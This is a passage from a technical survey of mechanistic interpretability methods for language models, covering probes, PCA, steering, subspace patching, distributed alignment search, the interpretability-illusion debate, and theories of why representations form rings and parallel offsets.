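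| Shape | Distance between labels | Monday–Tuesday | Monday–Thursday | Monday–Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π × the smaller of δ and 1 − δ) | 0.87 | 1.95 | 0.87 |
| Separate clusters | 1 for any two different labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each shape, the method then takes three steps:

1. Build the ideal shape. Put the squared distances in a matrix *D* and compute *B* = −½*HDH*, where *H* is a matrix that subtracts averages. The leading eigenvectors of *B*, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, give the coordinates *Y* of each example on the ideal shape. For the circle, these are seven evenly spaced points.
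2. Fit a linear map from the activations to those points, *W* = *Y*ᵀ*X*(*X*ᵀ*X* + αI)⁻¹. Tiblias and colleagues set α, which discourages large weights, to 0.1.
3. Measure the misfit on new activations. This quantity, called stress, is *S* = Σ(‖*W*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖ − *d*ᵢⱼ)² / Σ*d*ᵢⱼ², where *d*ᵢⱼ is the ideal distance and the sums run over all pairs of examples. A perfect fit has a stress of 0.

The method is in effect a linear probe that predicts positions on a shape. It works best when the researcher has labels and a short list of plausible shapes, since it can't discover a shape that isn't on the list. Representational similarity analysis also compares sets of distances, but it doesn't fit a map from activations to positions.

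Tiblias and colleagues found that different shapes often had very similar stress scores. In repeated cross-validation, the best shape for most tasks was not clearly better than those ranked second to fourth. To separate the shapes, they resampled the data 500 times and tested the differences in rank. I'd put limited weight on the resulting significance levels, because the number of resamples can be increased without collecting new data. The method also can't distinguish shapes for a category with only two values, since two points have only one distance between them. Shuffling the labels is a useful check. In one test on durations and starting dates, it lowered the fit score, −log *S*, from 2.17 to 0.47 in a small Llama model.

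### Principal components and k-means

When the activations have no labels, the usual first step is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average activation and finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix.

PCA finds the category only if the category is a major source of variation. In the two-dimensional example, with equally large classes, the overall covariance is [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. The first principal component is roughly (1, 0.55), which is 29 degrees from the centroid difference, on the opposite side from the discriminant. Its AUC is only 0.83 because it aligns with the noise that the discriminant cancels.

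PCA works much better on well-matched examples. Marks and Tegmark used sets of statements that varied little except in truth. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the true and false statements separated clearly along the first two components. When they read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, the leading components sometimes reflected that word, with a cluster for statements ending in "China". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports a case in which labels weren't needed, because the first principal component held almost all the information about the order in which entities appeared, as did the first PLS direction. PCA is most useful for a first look at the data, or for reducing the number of dimensions before computing a discriminant.

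The k-means algorithm groups activations into *k* clusters, starting from *k* points, with both the number and the points chosen by the researcher. It assigns each activation to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the activations and their assigned points, but the final clusters can depend on the starting points, so it is worth trying several sets.

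K-means works best when the clusters are compact, roughly round and similar in size. It tends to split long, thin clusters across the middle, and it returns *k* clusters even if the data has none. With *k* = 12, it would split a smooth ring of dates into 12 groups whether or not the model distinguishes months. Sparse autoencoders also work without labels, but learn many overlapping directions at once.

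### Equivalent coordinates

Stretching an axis changes displacements and readouts in opposite ways, as in the earlier example of the steering vector and the probe. The 39-degree angle in the worked example therefore depends on the choice of units. If we double every value of the second coordinate, the discriminant becomes proportional to (1, −0.4), and its angle to the centroid difference falls to 22 degrees.

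Yao and colleagues give the general rule that if a change of coordinates turns each activation *h* into *Ah*, a displacement *v* becomes *Av* and a readout *w* becomes (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*. They prove that no fixed rule can turn readouts into displacements consistently under every such change. Doing so requires a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Code stores both as lists of *d* numbers, so people can easily compare them without noticing that they have chosen a metric.

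The difference of centroids and the plain discriminant need no metric, because the first transforms correctly as a displacement and the second as a readout. PCA does need one, because the direction of greatest variance depends on the units. The penalty in a logistic probe and the λ in the adjusted discriminant need one too. Lengths also need a fixed scale. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in the Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, so adding a vector of length 10 would be a very different intervention in each.

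The two rules also apply when moving a vector from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between pairs of models on neutral text. They transferred displacements with the map from the first model to the second, and readouts with the transpose of the map from the second to the first. The transferred readouts kept 81 to 91% of the second model's above-chance AUC, and the transferred displacements kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect.

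The cosine between two of an attention head's key vectors can change without changing what the network does. A head computes a short vector called a query at the current token and another called a key at each token it can read from. The dot product of the query and a key, called the score, determines how much weight that token gets. For example, a query (2, 3) and two keys, (1, 0) and (1, 1), give scores of 2 and 5, and the cosine between the keys is 0.71. If we edit the model's weights to triple the second coordinate of every key and divide the second coordinate of every query by three, the query becomes (2, 1) and the keys become (1, 0) and (1, 3). The scores are still 2 and 5, so the model produces exactly the same outputs, but the cosine between the keys falls to 0.32.

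Many transformers use rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its queries and keys. This rules out stretching one coordinate of a pair alone, but one can still scale each pair by a different factor, so cosines between keys remain arbitrary. Yao and colleagues note that KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys based on their cosine similarity, could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. They suggest instead measuring how much the attention scores would change, on average over the model's actual queries, if one key replaced another. Rescaling the queries and keys doesn't affect this measure.

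The residual stream doesn't have this problem, because the model computes queries and keys from the stream, and rescaling them doesn't change the stream. This removes one objection to measuring cosines there, but doesn't show that the ordinary cosine is the right measure.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one trained model's weights are facts about that model, but argue that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion should show that the angles are stable across training runs.

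For comparing two readouts, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, offer a metric with a clear meaning:

*u*ᵀΣ*w* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* × *w*ᵀΣ*w*)

Here Σ is the covariance of all the activations in the test data, including the difference between classes. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data, so changing coordinates doesn't affect it. Ying and colleagues used the correlation between probes trained on two different tasks to predict how well the first probe would work on the second task. It explained at least 93% of the variation in AUC in every setting they tried, while the ordinary cosine explained 6 to 72%. When the second task's probe was a difference of centroids, the figure for the correlation fell to 79%.

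## Testing whether the model uses the encoding

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the category. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of adding one neuron to a working language model. The neuron outputs +1 when the subject of a sentence is feminine and −1 when it is masculine, and it has no connections to later layers. A probe can read gender from it perfectly, but the model behaves exactly as it did before.

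Ordinary networks have plenty of room for unused information. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix to produce 768. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that this matrix must send at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation to zero. Those dimensions form its nullspace, and changes confined to it can't affect the output. The model may also use a category that can be read from its activations, but for a different purpose from the one being tested. Gender, for example, affects whether "he" or "she" comes next but shouldn't affect whether the verb is singular.

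*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition, and interventions test the second.

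### Erasing a direction

The simplest intervention removes an activation's component along a direction *v* of length 1:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*

To erase a subspace, researchers set the activation's component to zero along each of several perpendicular directions that span the subspace. Zero may be an unusual value for a component, so setting it to its average over the dataset often disrupts the model less.

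If the model relies on the category at this point, removing it there should lower the model's accuracy on tasks that need the category and leave its other abilities intact. If nothing changes, that is fairly weak evidence against the model using the category, because it may keep a second copy elsewhere. Sutter and colleagues also cite earlier findings that language models can compensate for removed components.

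Erasing the wrong direction can also leave the category readable. In the earlier two-dimensional example, erasing the centroid difference gives the two classes the same average, and no linear probe can then tell them apart if they are Gaussian. But if we erase the linear discriminant instead, the averages still differ, and a new probe reaches an AUC of about 0.75. So it is worth training a new probe after the erasure, before drawing conclusions from the model's behaviour.

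Sutter and colleagues erased a plane in Llama 3.1 8B that appeared to hold the carry in two-digit addition, the 1 that moves to the tens column when the ones digits add up to more than 9. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. About 45% of randomly chosen sums need a carry, so a model that could no longer carry would have done far worse.

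### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a vector:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

If *v* encodes the category and the model uses it, the output should change to suit the new value. The change should grow with α, at least at first, and reverse when α is negative. The change should also appear in every answer that depends on the category. In the Wugfest texts, a vector for "later" should change the model's answers to both "Which event came first?" and "Was Wugfest the earlier or the later event?" If it affects only the second answer, it may just be making the word "later" more likely. If the vector has no effect at any strength that leaves the model's text fluent, that is evidence against the model using the encoding.

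Steering tests a more specific prediction than erasure does, because the model should give a particular new answer and not just become less accurate. However, a successful test doesn't show that the model normally stores the category along *v*. Sutter and colleagues found directions in trained models where a push changes the number of a verb, because later layers respond to it, even though the inputs themselves never differ along those directions. Pushing in a straight line can also produce an activation that no real input would, so researchers sometimes steer along curves for categories such as weekdays. For tasks, they often steer with function vectors.

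### Patching a subspace from another run

Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model computed on another input. Makelov and colleagues give the example of running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saving one component's activation, and inserting it when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", that component matters for recalling the location. But a whole component may encode many features at once, so patching it provides little evidence about any one direction.

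Subspace patching replaces only the part of interest. Let *h* be the activation in the run that the researcher wants to change, called the base, and *s* the activation in the run that supplies the new value, called the source. Patching along *v* gives

*h*′ = *h* + (*v*·*s* − *v*·*h*)*v*

The patched activation matches the source along *v* and the base in every direction at right angles to it.

Suppose the base is "Wugfest took place before Daxday. This note is about Wugfest." and the source is "Blenkmas took place after Torvday. This note is about Blenkmas." A researcher patches the candidate direction at the last full stop, then asks whether the event in the note came first or second. If the direction encodes the order and the model uses it, the model should now answer that Wugfest came second, without switching to Blenkmas. If the answer stays the same, the model may not use the direction,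 or it may recompute the order at later tokens by attending to the first sentence.

### Distributed alignment search

The methods so far need a candidate direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others developed, learns a subspace by testing how well it plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm. For addition, the algorithm might add the ones, set a carry to 1 if the total exceeds 9, and add the carry to the tens. To look for the carry, DAS works as follows:

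1. Choose a base and a source, such as 27 + 64, which has a carry of 1, and 18 + 11, which has a carry of 0.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but with the carry from the source. The answer is now 81 instead of 91.
3. Rotate both of the network's activations with a matrix *R*, copy the first *k* coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back. If *P* is a matrix that keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the rest to zero, then *h*′ = *R*⁻¹(*PRs* + (*I* − *P*)*Rh*).
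4. Let the network finish its computation from *h*′, and adjust *R* to reduce −log *p*(81), where *p*(81) is the probability that the network gives to 81.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs, changing only *R* and keeping the network's weights fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of held-out pairs for which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer. A high score is evidence that the network uses the variable. The evidence in this example is better than for an ordinary patch because 81 is not the right answer to either sum, so copying the source's answer wouldn't produce it. A low score counts against a variable of that size at that site.

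The search can take a lot of computing. *PLOT* (2026) notes that DAS has to start from a chosen site, such as a layer, so finding the right one may require fitting many alignments. The researcher must also choose *k*, although *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a variant called Boundless DAS learns it.

In one early success, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. The researchers reported that no grouping of the network's neurons matched this algorithm, but a rotation of one hidden layer did.

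DAS can also overfit. Makelov and colleagues found this was a concern when the training sentences contained only a few names, so they tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

### Controls for an intervention

A change in the model's output can have several causes other than the one the researcher has in mind. Four controls help to rule them out:

| Control | What to do | Rival explanation it removes |
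|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Repeat the intervention along random directions of equal norm | Any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
| Wrong category | Use a direction for something else, such as the language of the text | Any meaningful direction changes this answer, perhaps by making the model less certain |
| No-change patch | Patch from the same run, then from another text with the same category value | The code has a bug, or the subspace also carries something else, such as the event's name |
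| Side effects | Test unrelated tasks and the model's predictions on ordinary text | The intervention has damaged the model in general |

In patching, a random control is fairer if it moves the activation as far as the real patch does. Giving the random direction a length of 1 doesn't ensure this, because the two activations may barely differ along that direction. The random patch would then do almost nothing, and the real one would look impressive by comparison.

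### The subspace-patching illusion

An intervention can pass all four controls and still mislead. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 when a category is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, and the network outputs whatever value it has. The network therefore outputs 0 for every input and does not use the category.

Now patch along *v* = (1, 1)/√2, from the source (1, 0) into the base (−1, 0). The source's component along *v* is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. Multiplying this by *v* gives (1, 1), so the patched activation is

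(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1. Patching the other way gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. The output matches the source's category in both cases, although the second coordinate did not encode the category before the patch. The patch turns a difference in the first coordinate, which does not affect the output, into a change in the second, which does.

A no-change patch from another (−1, 0) has no effect, as it should. Random directions would rarely expose the problem in a real network, because few of them combine two such coordinates. Erasing *v* is also misleading, because it turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5) and changes the output. Three other checks do expose the problem here. The output stays at 0 if we replace the whole activation with the source's, patch either coordinate alone, or erase the whole plane.

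Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave the keys to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use that record to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes very little, but Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in its hidden activations that appeared to encode the order of the names.

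They measured how much each patch closed the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Patching along the MLP direction closed 46.7% of the gap, but only 13.5% without the part of the direction that lay in the nullspace. Patching the MLP's entire hidden activation widened the gap by 8%. They also found a direction in the residual stream that closed 140.7% of the gap, so that the model preferred the wrong name on average. This direction still closed 127.5% without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore.

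The larger model GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern with facts. Patches along single directions could make it give the wrong location for the Eiffel Tower, but they had no effect without their nullspace part. Makelov and colleagues showed that some methods of editing facts in a model's weights are nearly equivalent to such patches, which explains why an edit can work in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact.

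Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that real activations vary both in directions that affect the output of later weights and in directions that don't (the nullspace), so a genuine encoding will usually have a part in the nullspace. Their example is a network from the original paper that turns a number *x* into the activation (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The third coordinate clearly encodes *x*. Patching its value from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1 changes the output to 5, but Wu and colleagues calculate that patching only the part outside the nullspace gives 1.8, so a genuine encoding would fail the test.

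I think this example is too small to show whether the test works in larger networks. The patch gives 1.8 because that part of the direction was left at its reduced length. If we scale it to length 1, the patch gives 5. But the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 would also pass the same test, because this network's output depends on only one direction.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. In their own study of the language model Alpaca, DAS scored around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that consistently closes half the gap is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' objection is also weaker against the GPT-2 XL results, where the patches did change answers.

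A deeper disagreement is whether the MLP holds two subspaces that both carry the order of the names but normally cancel out, which a patch might separate. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely to be common. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the result doesn't depend on anything the layer learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, since every update to a token passes through it, and using more than the final output to check the result.

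### The nonlinear alignment problem

DAS uses rotations, so it can find a variable only if the variable occupies a flat subspace. To find other encodings, one could replace *R* with a more flexible reversible function, called an alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on this function, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it, under fairly weak assumptions:

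- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the map can recover the exact input from the activation. Swapping a variable between two inputs usually creates a combination that no real input produces, so the map can send that combination to any activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires.

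The theorem only guarantees that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found some by training. When the task was to compare two pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the variables. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared. The most complex map scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

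They then tried the task with two names on the Pythia language models. Nonlinear maps scored 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage. When the model could not do the task, the high scores must have come from the map itself. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

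This is a good reason to restrict the alignment map before seeing the results. A linear map is a reasonable choice if independent evidence suggests that the encoding is linear, but its success can't show that *all* the model's variables are linear. Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for choosing between a simple map with a lower score and a complex one with a higher score. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address much the same problem for probes. At a minimum, researchers should try the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and test it on new material, because the nonlinear maps did badly when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

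Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent model follows. Under this rule, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They searched Pythia 1B for a variable that implements this rule, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. They found a subspace where swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb. The map had combined a direction that separates genders with one that controls verbs.

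They call this a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever two such directions exist and the classes are separated well enough. Rotations can also create one, under stricter conditions. Neither direction has to be in a nullspace, unlike in the original illusion. These examples were in the residual stream, so restricting the search to the residual stream is not a complete safeguard.

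To detect parasite features, the researchers moved activations to points all over a plane in activation space and recorded the outputs. For real subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs, and sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs. For the invented rule, masculine and feminine subjects were clearly separated, but both lay where the output didn't change. The direction that separated them was at right angles to the direction that controlled the verb. Right angles alone don't prove that two directions are unrelated, but mapping the outputs across the plane shows much more than a single accuracy score.

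### Replies and benchmarks

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because even a contrived map gives a researcher real control over the network. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a model decides whether a price lies between two numbers, a variable found with prices in dollars should still work with prices in Turkish lira. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on such variations. In 2025 they knew of no nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, which gives some support to starting with linear maps.

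The main public comparison of these methods is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, *MIB*, 2025), which covers four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks tests how well a method can locate a given variable and change the model's behaviour through it. DAS did best on this track, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that used nonlinear functions during training. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduced a method that learns the local geometry of activations without labels. This method consistently beat other unsupervised methods on the benchmark's multiple-choice and factual tasks, and was often competitive with supervised ones.

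A method can score higher without finding what the model uses. On the benchmark's addition task, rotations could not locate the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. The slightly more flexible linear map from the gender experiment could, and it changed the model's answers as the algorithm predicted. But the map found the plane that Sutter and colleagues erased with almost no effect on addition, and that plane had the same right-angled layout as the invented gender rule. The model may still represent the carry in some other way.

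## Why training produces lines, circles and parallel offsets

Supervised multidimensional scaling and distributed alignment search both work better with a good guess about the shape of the encoding. Several theories now suggest what that shape might be, based either on how often words appear together or on how training adjusts the weights.

### How similarities produce a ring

Suppose a model's vectors for the seven days of the week must reproduce a set of similarities, measured as dot products. Each day has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the days next to it, 0.2 with days two away and 0.1 with days three away, which is the furthest apart two days can be because the week wraps round. Monday's row of the similarity matrix is (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5). Each later row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A matrix with this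 pattern is called circulant.

An eigenvector of the matrix is a pattern of seven numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. As in supervised multidimensional scaling, multiplying each length-1 eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates.

For a circulant matrix, waves are eigenvectors. Number the days *j* = 0 to 6 and take cos(2π*kj*/7), which completes *k* waves in a week. The matrix replaces each day's value with a weighted sum of the values on the days before and after it. Because cos(*a* + *b*) + cos(*a* − *b*) = 2 cos *a* cos *b*, the result is the same wave multiplied by

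λₖ = 1 + 2[0.5 cos(2π*k*/7) + 0.2 cos(4π*k*/7) + 0.1 cos(6π*k*/7)]

The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, so all the waves except the constant one come in pairs:

| Waves per week | Eigenvalue | Dimensions | Share of the variation between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.35 | 2 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2 | 14% |

The constant pattern gives every day the same coordinate, so it doesn't separate them. The leading pair places day *j* at 0.62 × (cos(2π*j*/7), sin(2π*j*/7)), which puts the days around a circle in calendar order. The next pair puts them on a smaller circle that the week goes around twice, so Monday's neighbours there are Thursday and Friday. Together, the days therefore form a ring that bends through six dimensions, and a two-dimensional plot leaves out 38% of the variation.

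The ring depends on similarity falling as days get further apart in the week. If every two different days had a similarity of 0.4, all six non-constant eigenvalues would be 0.6, and no pair of dimensions would stand out. The days would be seven equally distant points, and their positions would not show the order of the week.

### Open sequences and parallel offsets

The sequence of decades doesn't return to its start. For example, three successive decades might have a similarity of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.2 between the first and last. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 × (1 − similarity), so it is 1 between neighbours and 1.6 between the ends. If the three decades lay on a straight line, the ends would be 2 apart, giving a squared distance of 4 and a similarity of −1. The middle decade therefore lies off the line between the other two, and the centred coordinates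 are (−0.63, 0.26), (0, −0.52) and (0.63, 0.26).

In longer sequences, the first component mainly separates the two ends, and the second separates the middle from both ends. Plotted together, they form an open, horseshoe-like curve. Later components oscillate faster and add ripples to the curve. A linear probe can still recover the order of the sequence.

Parallel offsets arise when the similarity between two words is a sum of separate contributions from their attributes. Suppose gender contributes β*ab* to the similarity, where *a* and *b* are the two words' gender values, +1 for feminine and −1 for masculine. Giving each word a coordinate equal to √β times its gender value reproduces this contribution. Changing a word's gender then moves it by 2√β along that coordinate, whatever else the word means, so king–queen and man–woman have the same offset. If the effect of gender depended on whether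 the word was royal, the two offsets could differ.

### Months and years in ordinary text

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced such similarities to word counts. They started from an earlier result that simple word-vector models learn to reproduce, approximately,

log(*P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ))

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate probabilities. In 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, this quantity depended mainly on the interval between two months, not on which months they were, and it fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. Pairs of years showed a similar pattern. Karkada and colleagues proved that this pattern gives word vectors wave-shaped coordinates, and that faster waves have smaller amplitudes.

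The predicted curves closely matched the vectors for months and for the years 1700 to 2020. The largest irregularities for years were kinks at the two world wars, caused by Wikipedia's heavy coverage of them. The language model Gemma 2 2B had similar curves in its activations. It also had similar activations for years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, because it reads years digit by digit.

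Karkada and colleagues then set every co-occurrence between two months to the level expected by chance. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a ring in the right order (they left out "May", which is also a verb). The order was still present in how often each month appears with other words. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the ring, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The fact that a group of words rarely appear together is therefore not enough to rule out a ring.

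The proofs cover word-vector models, not transformers, and the removal experiment also used word vectors. The theory predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes well but usually gets their absolute size wrong. For Gemma, the evidence shows that the shapes match, but not that changing the text would change them.

### When a network keeps the ring

A network with enough dimensions could give each month its own perpendicular direction, and the months would not form a ring. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a network has too few dimensions to do this. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia.

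Overlap between features can help a network when the features are correlated, although the toy models of superposition treated it as noise. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". This higher reading is often correct, and when it isn't, the network can filter out the false reading if it is weak. In one autoencoder, other words in the passage improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it.

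In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues gave an autoencoder 12 features whose correlations wrapped round like those of the months. The arrangement it learned depended on how many dimensions it had to represent them. With fewer than six, it arranged the features in a ring. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs and filtered out the interference. With 12, it made them all perpendicular. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the ring because it needs smaller weights in total.

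The months became perpendicular in smaller Wikipedia autoencoders than the first ten Roman numerals did. Two categories with equally regular statistics may therefore have different shapes in the same network. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because an autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, while a language model also has to compute with it.

The computation a task requires can produce a ring or a map by itself. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using data in which every pair of cities appeared equally often. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities, with an *R*² of 0.98. The task explains this, since subtracting one city's coordinates from the other's gives the direction. Keeping only the coordinate subspace lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that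 subspace lowered it to 22%. Networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, form circles for a similar reason.

A language model might arrange the weekdays in a ring because of how their names co-occur in the training text, because a ring is useful for date arithmetic, or both. Researchers can test the first explanation by comparing the ring with co-occurrence counts. They can test whether the model uses the ring by intervening on it while the model solves date problems.

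### Distances along a curve

Researchers can't work out directly from co-occurrence counts how far apart two values should be on a curve. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as years with the number of years between them. It assumes that each value has its own point on a continuous curve or surface, and that the cosine similarity of nearby points falls smoothly with the square of the distance between their values.

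Suppose two values of a concept are a small distance *s* apart and the cosine between their vectors is about 1 − *cs*², where *c* is a constant. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between the points is 2 × (1 − cosine), or about 2*cs*², so the points are about √(2*c*) × *s* apart. The length of the curve is the sum of many such steps, so it is proportional to distance in the concept, even if the curve bends so much that the straight-line distance between far-apart points is not.

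Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 Small. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order but weren't evenly spaced. A logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and measured distances. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901. Dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model fitted an evenly spaced yearly cycle with a correlation of 0.97, and colours fitted a colour wheel less well.

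The logarithmic result needs a test on another model. Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithmic scale after the plain scale failed, and they chose 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. If the explanation is right, the date should be later for a model trained on later text. The result also conflicts with the assumption that similarity depends only on the number of years between two dates, which would make the curve equally long for every decade.

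The two theories also conflict mathematically. With the exponential fall-off that Karkada and colleagues fitted, 1 − cosine shrinks in proportion to distance rather than its square, so the measured curve gets longer as one adds points between existing ones. Keeping only the leading components smooths the curve and avoids the problem. Modell and colleagues generally needed low-dimensional projections for a good fit, although they doubted that the discarded components were mostly noise.

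Bending may also be useful. A weighted sum of coordinates can compute only a linear function of the year if the years lie on a straight line. If the curve also has coordinates that follow the square and cube of the year, a later layer can pick out the middle of the century in one linear step.

### The pressure from next-word prediction

The way a language model chooses its next word gives another reason to expect parallel offsets. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, made this argument for the last layer. There, the model scores each candidate word by the dot product of the final activation *f*(*x*) and the word's stored vector *g*. It follows that

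ln[*p*(king) / *p*(queen)] = *f*(*x*)·[*g*(king) − *g*(queen)]

Some contexts, such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a", leave gender open. If the odds of the masculine word against the feminine one are the same for king–queen as for man–woman in all such contexts, then the vector differences king − queen and man − woman have the same dot product with every such context's activation *f*(*x*). The two differences are therefore equal within the subspace those activations span.

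Real text rarely has such uniform odds, so in their second argument Jiang and colleagues looked at contexts that make the gender clear. The wrong word should have a probability near zero in these contexts, so training keeps widening the gap between the two words' scores. They proved that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, turns all the differences towards a single direction that separates the two sets of contexts most widely. The proof holds the activations fixed, uses a simplified loss, and assumes that each concept has two values and that each word corresponds to exactly one combination of values.

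A serious gap in both arguments is that they don't apply to the earlier layers, whose activations don't enter the formula directly. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probing and steering for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15, and they list this advantage of the middle layers as an open problem. They also note that the non-linear encodings in their survey appeared most often in the last layer, where the theory gives the strongest reason to expect linear ones.

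### How offsets become parallel during training

Jiang and colleagues' proof describes where training ends up in an idealised case. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solve for the whole course of training in a simpler network. Their inputs combine two binary concepts, shape (circle or square) and colour (red or blue). They compute the offset from circles to squares once for red objects and once for blue ones, and call the cosine between the two offsets *abstraction*. A cosine of 1 means the offsets are parallel.

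The result depends on a ratio ν. Its numerator is the strength of the part of the data that depends on the particular combination of shape and colour, and its denominator is the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. In a linear network with one hidden layer, abstraction ends at

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ is the ratio for the inputs and ν_y the ratio for the outputs the network has to learn. If νₓ = 1, the inputs have no parallel structure at all. With ν_y = 0.04, the hidden layer still reaches 0.67. With clean labels that name shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and the offsets become exactly parallel. Text prediction has noisier targets, so exact parallels are less likely there.

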